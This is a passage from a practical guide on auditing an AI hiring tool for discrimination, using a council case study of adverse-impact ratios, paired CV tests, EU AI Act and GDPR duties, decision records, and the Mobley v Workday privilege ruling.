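The guidelines allow for some of these problems. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. An employer with too few applicants can look at results over a longer period. The council will have to do this for its smaller groups once the tool is in use.

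Significance tests also have weaknesses, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant if there are enough applicants, and serious discrimination may not be if there are too few. US courts therefore tend to look at both the size of the gap and its significance. The council should do the same, and its result is clear on both measures.

The team should also check more than one cut-off. If recruiters start at the top of the shortlist and stop when they have enough candidates to interview, the top fifty places matter more than the other 478. A provider could set a cut-off that men and women pass at equal rates, even though most of the women who pass rank near the bottom of the shortlist.

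The rule's official status in the US is now in doubt. NT Lakis reports that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own rules, effective 31 July 2026. The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines, but does not expect this to change how other agencies apply them, according to the National Law Review. Comparing selection rates will remain useful whatever happens to the guidelines, because an employer can still find a problem before a claimant does.

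### Can the council justify the difference?

The statistics show only a gap that the council needs to explain. Finding people who can do the job is clearly a legitimate aim, but whether the tool's way of ranking applicants is appropriate and necessary to achieve it depends on what causes the gap.

Suppose the data scientist traces most of the disparity to one feature, "gaps in employment". The tool ranks people lower if they have spent time out of work, and more of the women have done so, often to look after children. Even if the council argued that people with recent experience need less training, it would struggle to call the criterion appropriate, let alone necessary, without evidence that people with gaps did the job worse. The data don't provide that evidence, because the tool learned from recruiters' decisions about whom to invite, which show only that recruiters disliked gaps.

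It would struggle even more if it couldn't say what caused the difference, because it would have no criterion to defend. Burrows warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

A system that accurately predicts people's interests may still discriminate. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed job advertisements for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time, and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, told the French equality regulator that the algorithm simply reached the people most interested, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. The regulator still found the system discriminatory in October 2025, as the Netherlands Institute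 for Human Rights had in February that year.

US law uses a three-step test to decide whether an employer's practice is justified. First, the claimant must show that the practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. Very few claimants win this way, according to Raghavan and Kim, perhaps because outsiders have little chance to try out alternatives.

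The employer and its provider can try out alternatives quite easily, since they can retrain a model without one feature and compare the results. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer checking whether a test is valid should also look for alternatives, and if two procedures are about equally valid, it should use the one with less adverse impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) treats hiring criteria such as aptitude tests and background checks as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. A US employer might use that reading to defend a penalty for career gaps, but a European employer could not rely on it.

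### When selection rates and error rates disagree

Comparing selection rates doesn't account for who is qualified. An alternative is to compare errors, such as how often the tool rejects qualified men and qualified women. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same tool discriminates.

Napolitano gives an example with two groups of 100 applicants. Fifty are qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. If a tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and recommends nobody else, it recommends 40 people from the first and 16 from the second. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but its impact ratio is 0.40. Another tool might recommend 30 people from each group, which gives a perfect ratio of 1, but it would miss at least 20 qualified people in the first group and recommend at least 10 unqualified people in the second.

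A better tool would not remove the conflict. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the tool selects, and f the share of unqualified people it selects by mistake. The group's selection rate is qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is:

(q₁ − q₂)(t − f)

This is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or t equals f. If t equals f, the tool is no better than choosing at random.

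How much the council can learn from error rates depends largely on whether it trusts its recruiters' past invitations as a record of who was qualified. If the recruiters turned down qualified women because of career gaps, a tool that copied their decisions perfectly would show no errors. Selection rates do not depend on past judgements, so they are the better starting point for a tool trained on those judgements. Error rates will become more informative if the council can get an independent measure of suitability.

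The choice of measure also affects who is harmed by the mistakes, so neither the provider nor the data scientist should make it alone. The lawyer can say which measures fit the legal test, and the recruiters can say how serious it is to interview an unsuitable person or miss a good one. Applicants can say which mistake harms them more. The senior manager should then choose the measure when setting the limit on lost accuracy, before anyone runs the test.

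### What the European standard would settle

The AI Act does not settle this choice for the council. In a paper featured on Legal Theory Blog (*Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026), Davis and Schwemer find that the Act mentions fairness in its recitals but does not require it. They expect any such requirement to come from technical standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps against it but, as *Standardised bias?* points out, leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

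The relevant standard is prEN 18283, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the draft would require a provider to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights
- choose a measure of bias for each risk and justify the choice
- fix how much error it will tolerate before it starts testing
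- record all this in a "bias profile" that forms part of the technical documentation

The draft would require providers to test the data and the system's output, but would only recommend testing the system's effects in the real world. Providers would also have to show that the system is acceptable, instead of presuming it is until someone finds a problem.

This would settle how a provider tests, and fixing the tolerances in advance should prevent some convenient choices, but it would not settle which measure is right for a hiring tool or how large a gap is too large. The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once and leaves the decision to the provider. The abstract in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, describes its scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", but a company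 could want something that harms applicants.

Once the EU cites the final standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. The presumption does not cover discrimination law. Napolitano also objects that only providers and the authorities would see the bias profile, so applicants would not learn which measure the provider chose. The council can get around this by asking for the profile before it signs the contract.

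### Testing without data on ethnicity or health

The council knows the sex of its applicants, but it may not know their ethnicity or whether they are disabled. The GDPR forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the council can test for age discrimination fairly freely, but it needs a specific legal basis to test for ethnic discrimination.

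The original AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The Digital Omnibus extended it to deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The council may use this data under *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the data (replace names with codes), control and document who sees it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data.

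DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that this may give companies a clearer route to test for discrimination in areas such as recruitment. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities raised the extension as a key concern while the Omnibus was still a proposal. They supported the aim of making the AI Act workable but did not want the Omnibus to weaken data protection. The provision permits testing but does not require it, so a council can still choose to leave ethnicity out.

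One condition is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, so a council that buys its tool can't send the provider a list of applicants with their ethnicity. The council could instead run the comparison itself and give the provider only the selection rates, as long as the groups are large enough that the figures don't identify anyone. The provider would then know which group the tool ranks lower, but would have to find the cause without the underlying data.

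Existing exceptions in UK law can cover bias testing, though none is specifically for it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an employer whose CV-scoring system may underrate some religious groups because of their past occupations. The employer asks a sample of applicants about their religion, relying on a provision that allows organisations to monitor equality of opportunity. A British council could ask about ethnicity in much the same way.

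#### Volunteers and estimates

The simplest method is to ask applicants to volunteer the information, and many public employers already use an equality monitoring form. But people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer. The council can at least compare the tool's shortlisting rates for people who answered and people who didn't. If the rates differ, the answers are a poor guide to everyone else. The form should go to someone outside recruitment, and applicants should know that recruiters will never see it.

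The alternative is to estimate ethnicity from other data. US lenders have long combined surnames and neighbourhoods with census figures to estimate how likely a person is to belong to each ethnic group. These estimates tend to understate discrimination. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and the method puts 20% of each into the other at random. The measured gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the real one, so a real gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6. In practice the mistakes are not random. Someone from a minority who lives in a mostly white area is especially likely to be put in the wrong group, and may also have had different chances at school and work.

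Estimating ethnicity does not avoid data protection law either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a sensitive characteristic may itself count as sensitive. Some applicants would also reasonably object to an employer guessing their ethnicity without telling them. The council should ask for volunteers first and use estimates, if at all, only to produce group totals.

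### Changing only the name

A paired test avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no information about real applicants' ethnicity. The tester copies an application and changes only a name or a similar cue, such as a pronoun or membership of a women's sports club. Any difference in how the tool treats the two versions must then come from the cue or from random variation in the tool's answers. Researchers have sent employers such pairs for decades. The method suits language models because a tester can run thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

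To analyse the results, the tester can ignore the pairs in which the tool treats both versions alike. If b is the number of pairs in which it shortlists only the man's version, and c the number in which it shortlists only the woman's, then:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If 40 pairs favour only the man and 20 favour only the woman, z is 20 / √60, or about 2.6, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should run each version several times and work out which person in each pair the model usually favours before calculating z.

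*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five widely used models scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with the candidates' identities assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. A test that compared only men with women would have missed the lower scores for Black men.

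Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined the popular remedy of instructing the model not to discriminate. Earlier work had suggested that this was enough. But when they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models showed bias despite being told not to discriminate. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

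The two studies had conflicting results for Black men, which is a good reason not to rely on general claims that language models favour one group or another. The result seems to depend heavily on the model and the instructions. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies. If the council's tool contains a language model, the provider should use real job descriptions to test the version and instructions that the council will use.

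Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by finding and neutralising the patterns inside a model that represent race and sex. A council that rents a commercial model can't do this itself, because it has no access to the model's internal workings.

A tool can pass a paired test and still discriminate. If the tester changes "Sarah" to "Daniel" on a CV but leaves a four-year career gap in place, the tool will rank both versions equally low. It treats men and women with the same CV alike but still shortlists far fewer women, because more of them have the gap. The council needs both paired tests, which mainly find direct discrimination, and comparisons of selection rates, which are better at finding indirect discrimination.

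### What could the council change?

Once it knows the cause of a gap, the team has several ways to respond:

| Change | What the council could do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Predict appraisals after a year instead of past invitations to interview | The council has appraisals only for people it hired |
| Data | Add applications from a group with few examples | The new examples may contain the same prejudice |
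| Features | Drop "gaps in employment" | Another feature may stand in for it |
| Threshold | Lengthen the shortlist for everyone | Women may still be near the bottom |
| Human process | Show recruiters the shortlist in random order, with some rejected applications | Recruiters may not have time, or may prefer the same people as the tool |
| Narrower use | Exclude jobs that attract many parents returning to work | Women applying for other jobs may still lose out |
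| Abandonment | Have recruiters read the applications without the tool | The tool learned its preferences from these recruiters |

Changing the target is usually best if the council can do it, because it deals with the cause. When the target is a prejudiced decision, a tool that predicts it more accurately is more prejudiced. Collecting more data helps when the tool makes mistakes about a group because it was trained on too few examples. The ICO points out that this can improve accuracy as well as fairness, though it means holding more information about a minority.

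Lengthening the shortlist is the easiest change but the least reliable. It will often raise the impact ratio, which would reach 1 if the council shortlisted everyone, but it doesn't change the ranking. Changes to the human process are more useful, but the council would have to check that recruiters read the extra applications and sometimes choose from them.

Narrowing the use of the tool deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the tool might be reliable for jobs with hundreds of similar applicants and poor for the rest. Before abandoning the tool, the council should check its record of how recruiters chose without it. If recruiters left out just as many women, abandoning it would save money but would not help the women.

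### What did the fairer version cost?

In the example, the provider retrains the tool without "gaps in employment" and runs it on the same 2,000 applications. It now shortlists 324 men (27%) and 204 women (25.5%). The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.94, and z falls to about 0.7, so chance could easily explain the remaining difference. The tool may still treat men and women differently, because the data are consistent with anything from a gap of about two percentage points in women's favour to one of about five in men's.

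The shortlist still has 528 names, but with 36 fewer men and 36 more women. The provider may report that the new version is less accurate. It probably is by the provider's measure, because it no longer copies the recruiters' dislike of career gaps. The council needs to know whether the new version finds fewer people who can do the job.

It can find out without reviewing all 2,000 applications. Most people are on both shortlists, so the two versions can differ only in the people who left and the people who joined. Recruiters could assess those applications against the requirements of the job, with names and employment dates hidden, and without knowing which version chose them. The loss of accuracy is then:

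(suitable people who left − suitable people who joined) / 528

If only 36 men left and 36 women took their places, the largest possible loss is 36 / 528, or just under 7%. This would happen only if all the men were suitable and none of the women were. If 25 of the men and 22 of the women were suitable, the loss would be three people, or about 0.6%. The senior manager can compare the result with the limit set before testing. More people may have changed places than the totals suggest, so the provider should supply both full lists.

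A small loss would also weaken the council's legal position, because it would show that a less discriminatory alternative works nearly as well. It would then be hard for the council to argue that the original version is necessary.

The council should be wary of a provider that keeps removing features until the tool passes. Raghavan and Kim describe this as common practice and suggest one motive is to avoid lawsuits. After enough attempts, a version may pass because it happens to suit those 2,000 applications, so the council should keep some applications back for a final test. It should also check which features the tool relies on in place of the one removed. If the tool now gives more weight to total years of full-time work, it may penalise mostly the same women.

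### Why not use a separate threshold for women?

The provider could equalise the selection rates exactly by shortlisting women from a score of, say, 60 and men from a score of 65. But a man who scored 63 would then miss out solely because of his sex, while a woman with the same score would be shortlisted. This is likely to be direct discrimination in EU law. The law allows some positive action, and the Court of Justice has let employers prefer a woman when candidates are equally qualified, provided they also consider each candidate individually, but an automatic bonus for every woman goes much further than that.

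In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Using group data to check a tool is different from using it to decide about a person. In the council's test, the provider looked at sex to find the problem, then removed a feature for everyone, which also helps men who took time off to care for a parent. Some techniques go further and use group data while training a model to make it both accurate and even-handed, but the finished model doesn't use an applicant's sex. Raghavan and Kim note that some scholars think these techniques avoid the legal problem, though developers don't yet use them widely.

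The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view. It regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cites a case that applied similar reasoning to sex. It relies on *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than the others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for keeping the results. But the court also accepted that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

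A US employer therefore has good reason to test early, before real applicants have results that a change could take away. Dropping career gaps as a criterion is also easier to defend if the employer does it because they don't measure ability to do the job, rather than to reach a particular ratio.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The council can now lower its rating for discrimination against women, at least for the types of job it tested. It can't do so for ethnic minorities until enough applicants have volunteered their ethnicity. It also can't do so for blind applicants, because there may be only a handful among the 2,000. The residual risk for these groups is still mostly unknown, and finding "no significant difference" in a very small group should not count as evidence of safety.

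Even if the provider judges the residual risk from its product acceptable, the senior manager must decide separately whether the council should use that product for these jobs and these applicants. The manager should sign the decision by name.

The manager can accept uncertainty, or a disadvantage that the lawyer believes the council can justify, but cannot accept unlawful discrimination, even if the affected group is small or the savings are large.

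Acceptance can also be partial. The manager might approve the version without the career-gap feature for office jobs, refuse it for jobs with too few applicants to test, and require recruiters to read every application from someone who has asked for a disability adjustment. If the provider wants to restore the feature, the manager has to decide again.

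## What should be written down, and what are the records for?

In two years, the provider may offer the council a new version of the tool with a "career continuity score". By then the data scientist may have left and another manager may be in charge. If the only record is a note that the council removed a feature "for fairness reasons", the council may not realise that the score is the same feature under a new name.

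A rejected applicant's lawyer, a judge or a market surveillance authority may also need the record to find out what the council knew when it chose the tool and what else it could have done. They will probably trust notes from the time of the decision more than an explanation the council writes after a complaint.

### What a usable record holds

For each important decision, the council should record:

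- what the tool or feature is for, and the alternatives the team considered, including not using the tool
- who took part, who disagreed, and why
- where the data came from and what they leave out
- which groups the team examined, and which it could not
- the test results, and the version of the tool they apply to
- the mitigations the team tried or rejected, with reasons
- the residual risk, and who accepted it
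- the date or event that will trigger a review

The council should record the alternatives it rejected, because it can hardly show that a criterion is necessary without a record of the other options it considered. These are easy to leave out because they no longer seem to matter once the council has decided. The record should also name the groups the team could not examine. If it doesn't mention blind applicants, for example, a later reader may assume that the team checked for discrimination against them and found none.

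The form of the questions also matters. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) describe how a company can audit its own AI systems before launch. They looked at the checklists that aircraft designers use and advise against yes/no questions, which encourage people to tick boxes. Asking "How did you test for bias?" instead of "Did you test for bias?" requires the team to describe its testing in a way that someone else can check.

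The same applies to human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A better record would name the reviewer and state what they may decide, when they should step in, and whom they should then tell. The council would name both the recruiter who reads low-ranked applications and the head of recruitment, who can suspend the tool.

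### The entry on career gaps

The council might record its decision to drop "gaps in employment" as follows. A real entry would give names as well as job titles.

| | Entry 14, 9 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Use the version of the tool without "gaps in employment" (version B) instead of the original (version A). This applies to all applicants, whatever their sex. |
| **Purpose of the feature** | The provider included it because it helped to predict whom our recruiters invited to interview. We want to find people who can do the job. |
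| **Alternatives rejected** | Keep the feature: we have no evidence that people with gaps do the job worse. Lengthen the shortlist: women could still be near the bottom. Use a lower cut-off for women: probably direct discrimination. Predict appraisals instead: we have them only for people we hired. |
| **Who took part** | Data scientist, discrimination lawyer, data protection lawyer, two recruiters, the provider's engineer. We also consulted rejected applicants. |
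| **Disagreement** | One recruiter wanted to keep the feature for finance jobs, where software and rules change quickly. The others preferred to ask all finance applicants about their knowledge of current software. |
| **Data** | 2,000 past applications that the provider did not use in training. Sex comes from the application form. |
| **Groups** | Examined: women and men, within each type of job. Not examined: ethnic minorities (too few people gave their ethnicity) and blind applicants (too few applications). |
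| **Results** | Impact ratio for women: 0.70 with version A, 0.94 with version B. Recruiters compared the people who left the shortlist with those who joined it. The loss of suitable candidates was 0.6%, within the limit in entry 9, which the director set before the test. |
| **Still to do** | The provider will report whether version B relies more on total years of full-time work, which could disadvantage the same women. We will run a final test on applications we kept back. |
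| **Residual risk** | Likelihood of discrimination against women: down from high to medium until we have done both checks. No change for the groups we did not examine. |
| **Accepted by** | Director of corporate services, for office jobs only, and on condition that both checks are satisfactory before we sign the contract. |
| **Review** | One year after first use. Earlier if the provider retrains the tool or proposes any feature based on employment dates, if we want to use the tool for other jobs, or if we uphold a complaint about it. |

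With this entry, the new manager would know to question the "career continuity score", because a score based on employment dates triggers a review. The manager could also see that the recruiter's objection concerned finance jobs, and reopen that question without repeating the whole assessment.

If the council changes its mind, it should add a new entry and leave the old one as it is. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell what the council knew in March 2027.

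### How the documents fit together

The entry belongs in a decision log, one of several documents that organisations keep about an AI system. They overlap, but each has a different use:

| Document | What it contains | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The system, the people it affects, the possible harms and the overall conclusion | The council's team |
| Risk register | A line for each harm, with its rating, the planned measures and the person responsible | The council's team |
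| Decision log | Dated decisions and the reasons for them | Whoever makes each decision |
| Datasheet | How someone collected a dataset, whom it covers and what it is suitable for | Whoever creates the dataset, here mostly the provider |
| Model card | What a model is for, how it was built and how well it works for different groups | The provider |
| Internal audit file | Evidence that auditors checked the development of the system | The developer's internal auditors |

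For the career-gap problem, the impact assessment would record the risk that the tool disadvantages women returning to work. The risk register would give the current rating and refer to entry 14 for the reasons. Entry 14 would refer to the model card for version B. The version matters because removing one feature can change how a model uses all the others, so results for version A are weak evidence about version B.

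Raji and colleagues show how a datasheet and a model card can reveal different problems. They imagine a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for its training images shows a rough balance of women and men, but about 78% of the people are 45 or younger, so the booth may work less well for older customers. The model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof that someone is happy.

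The audit has five stages. The auditors first examine what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then find out who is building it, interview those people and list the ways it could fail. Next they collect the datasheets, model cards and other documents. If any are missing, the auditors may have to write them or make the engineers do it. They then test the system by trying to make it fail. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a plan with the engineers, which may mean giving up the project.

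The documents from all five stages go into what Raji and colleagues call an "algorithmic design history file". They took the idea from US law, which requires medical device manufacturers to keep a file to prove that they controlled the design process. The file should let someone reconstruct the key decisions, and a shorter audit report summarises it. The council can't produce such a file for a tool it didn't build, but it can ask the provider for the report.

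A complete audit file can still present the company too favourably. Internal auditors can see training data and early versions of a system that outsiders can't, but they work for the organisation they are auditing. Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can become a way to manage the organisation's reputation.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), gives guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's possible effects on individuals and societies, and how to document the assessment. It is for organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. It also explains how to make the assessment part of an organisation's wider risk management, which is probably its most useful contribution here, because an assessment is easy to forget if it isn't in the council's ordinary risk register. The standard covers impacts in general, so a council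 following it would still need a discrimination lawyer to say which differences between groups matter in law.

### How long to keep the records

The EU AI Act puts most documentation duties on the provider. Under *Article 11*, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep the documentation up to date. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. *Article 18* requires the provider to keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years.

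*Article 12* also requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs could show when the tool ranked a particular application and which version it used. *Article 19* sets a minimum of six months for providers to keep the logs they control, and *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. For hiring tools, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

Six months is too short for the council, which plans to review the tool after a year and may need even longer to collect enough applications from its smaller groups. None of these periods applies to the council's record of why it chose version B, so the council will have to set a period for its decision log itself. It would make sense to keep the log for as long as the council uses the tool, and then until the deadline for legal claims has passed.

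Under data protection law, however, organisations should not keep personal data longer than they need it. Since the council must eventually delete any ethnicity data it uses to test for bias, its record of the test should include the group totals and the method so that people can still understand the result.

California requires employers to keep much more. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) extends the retention period for employment records from two years to four. The rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025, cover applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data", which includes the data that go into a tool, its output, and any data used to customise it for a particular employer. After a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records, including those of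 everyone else who applied for the same job. It must keep them until the case is over or the time for suing has run out, whichever is later.

Unlike California's privacy rules, these regulations apply to cities, so a Californian council would have to follow them. It would also have to keep data on the race, sex and national origin of each applicant, either on a form separate from the application or as statistical summaries. It would have to justify not having data on ethnicity, which a European council would need a justification to collect.

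Storing all these records costs money and creates privacy risks. Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) suggests that some smaller employers may decide that an automated tool isn't worth the trouble. That seems reasonable for an employer with few applicants, who could read the applications instead.

### What the provider must hand over

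The council can fill in the parts of its record about its jobs and recruiters by itself, but only the provider knows how it built the tool.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also describe any "known or foreseeable circumstance" in which using the tool may create risks to fundamental rights. The council must use this information in its data protection impact assessment where relevant.

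The provider has to give information about the tool's training data and its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". This seems always appropriate for a tool that ranks job applicants, but a provider could argue that overall accuracy is enough. Even useful information may be about the provider's other customers. The council needs results for its own jobs and applicants, which Article 13 doesn't mention.

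The council should therefore use the contract to obtain:

- the definition of a "good applicant" that the provider used in training, the list of features, and how much the tool relies on each
- results by group for every version the council tests, and a list of the versions that the provider tried and dropped
- notice before the provider retrains the tool or changes a feature, with time to test the new version
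- logs and applicant data in a format that the council can read without the provider's software, both during the contract and when it ends
- retention periods at least as long as the council's own
- help with complaints, investigations and court cases, and permission to show test results to the authorities and outside assessors

Some providers will refuse to list the features because competitors could copy them. The council could offer to keep the list confidential or to have an independent expert inspect it. If the provider still refuses, the council should record the refusal and consider it when deciding whether to buy, because the council may later have to defend a criterion it has never seen.

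A current US lawsuit shows why it matters who holds the data. In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. He is suing Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He and the other claimants asked the court to order Workday to produce data on its customers' applicants. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the contract gives customers ownership of their data, and the court found that Workday did not have enough control over the data to be required to produce it. But *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some of the customers had already told the claimants to ask Workday.

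The council therefore needs a contractual right to the rankings, even if it owns the data. Without one, it will depend on the provider's goodwill if a court orders it to produce rankings that only the provider can retrieve. Data Protection Report also recommends contract terms that require vendors to keep the data or return them.

### Can a careful record be used against its author?

Entry 14 would help the council if a woman rejected under version B sued. The council could show that it looked for discrimination, found a problem, and dealt with it before using the tool. South Wales Police had nothing comparable to show the court in *Bridges*.

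But suppose the council had already been using version A for a year. The same entry would give women who applied that year an impact ratio, a likely cause, and the council's statement that it had no evidence to justify the feature. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) warns US employers that a badly structured bias audit can become the claimant's "Exhibit A".

Some employers may decide it is safer not to test. Others will test but try to keep the results secret through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice. HR Law Watch advises employers to have outside lawyers start or direct any review of an AI tool. The National Law Review recommends beginning every important audit this way and writing a separate summary for regulators afterwards.

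#### What the court decided in *Mobley*

The claimants in the case against Workday wanted the data, code and results of its bias tests. They argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not the work of data scientists. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold the material, because its lawyers had chosen and organised the data as well as ordering the tests, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that the district judge left the ruling in place on 24 June.

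The claimants also argued that Workday had given up its privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The judge disagreed because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed and had not relied on them in court. A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who say its product discriminated against them.

The ruling protects the lawyers' choices about what to test and how, but not the raw applicant data, and it does not bind other courts. The judge also ordered Workday to hand over the workforce reports it had prepared for federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, warns that privilege probably won't cover routine compliance testing that a company later tries to label as legal advice. An employer that tells the court it tested for bias and found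 none also risks having to disclose the data.

#### Why secrecy is a poor solution

An employer that wants to keep its tests secret will find it hard to use them in its defence. This matters particularly in California, where employment regulations make anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence" of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. Courts can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. The regulations don't require testing, as CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* points out, but they make it riskier to do none. The Council of Europe's proposal to shift the burden of proof onto organisations that took no preventive measures would have a similar effect.

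Secrecy also makes problems harder to fix. Workday shared its test results only with people who needed them for legal advice. If the council did the same, its recruiters could not explain why people have career gaps, and the provider's engineers would not know what to change. US lenders that hide test results from their modellers already have this problem.

An employer that refuses to test its tool can still be liable for indirect discrimination, because not knowing about it is no defence. If the employer has kept its applicant records, as California requires, a claimant's expert can calculate the impact ratio from them. The employer would then learn about the problem in court, after the tool had rejected many more people.

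Protected self-testing is a possible compromise. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of certain voluntary tests for discrimination confidential, but it must take appropriate corrective action if the results show a likely violation. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending testers of different ethnicities to ask for a loan. It doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files, and the lender loses the protection if it uses the results in its own defence.

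A similar rule for hiring would protect an employer that ran paired tests with invented CVs, but not one that compared the selection rates of real applicants. If lawmakers extended the protection to both, it would encourage more testing, but people the tool had already rejected would find it harder to prove their case. It would be fairer to protect the employer's analysis only if the employer fixes the problem, and to let claimants see the applicant records.

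In the EU, the council must send the results of its FRIA to the market surveillance authority, so it could not keep its whole assessment secret. It can still ask its lawyer for a separate, confidential opinion on how a court would view the tool. The facts, the test results and the reasons for the decision belong in the ordinary record, where the people who run the tool can use them.

The team should also word its records carefully. If it writes "The tool is sexist", a claimant could quote that conclusion, and the council might not be able to support it. "Version A shortlists women at 0.70 times the rate of men, mainly because of career gaps" is more precise and more useful to the person who has to fix the tool. But careful wording won't protect a council that records this result and uses version A anyway.

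## How is the system watched once it is in use?

The council tested version B on past applications but will use it on future ones. A tool that passed its tests can later discriminate if the applicants, the jobs, the software or the recruiters' habits change. The council therefore has to keep measuring the tool's results and decide in advance which ones will require action.

### Why a fair system can become unfair

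Suppose the council starts to allow working from home, and more parents apply for office jobs, some of whom have worked part-time. If few past applicants had worked part-time, the earlier test gives little evidence of how version B ranks people who have. The jobs can change too. If the council replaces its accounting software, the tool may keep giving higher ranks for years of experience with the old system, which mostly helps older applicants.

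A gap can also open when the tool works as before. Suppose it shortlists 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. If 32% of the women who apply are qualified, it shortlists 0.32 × 60% + 0.68 × 10% = 26% of women. If a recruitment campaign then attracts many women with little experience, and only 22% are qualified, it shortlists 21%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when only the share of qualified people in a group changes, error rates stay the same but other measures of fairness can change. A wider gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool has become worse.

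The provider may also retrain the tool on the council's recent invitations. The tool would then partly learn from its own rankings, because those rankings influenced whom the recruiters invited.

Finally, recruiters may follow the tool's advice for some groups and override it for others. Version B shortlists 27% of men and 25.5% of women, an impact ratio of 0.94. If recruiters then invite 50% of the shortlisted men but 35% of the shortlisted women, 13.5% of all male applicants and 8.9% of all female applicants get an interview. The impact ratio for the whole process is then 0.66. Recruiters may also override the tool too rarely because of "automation bias", the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that people may approve a computer's recommendation without the time, context or skills to judge it.

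### Fairness drift in surgery

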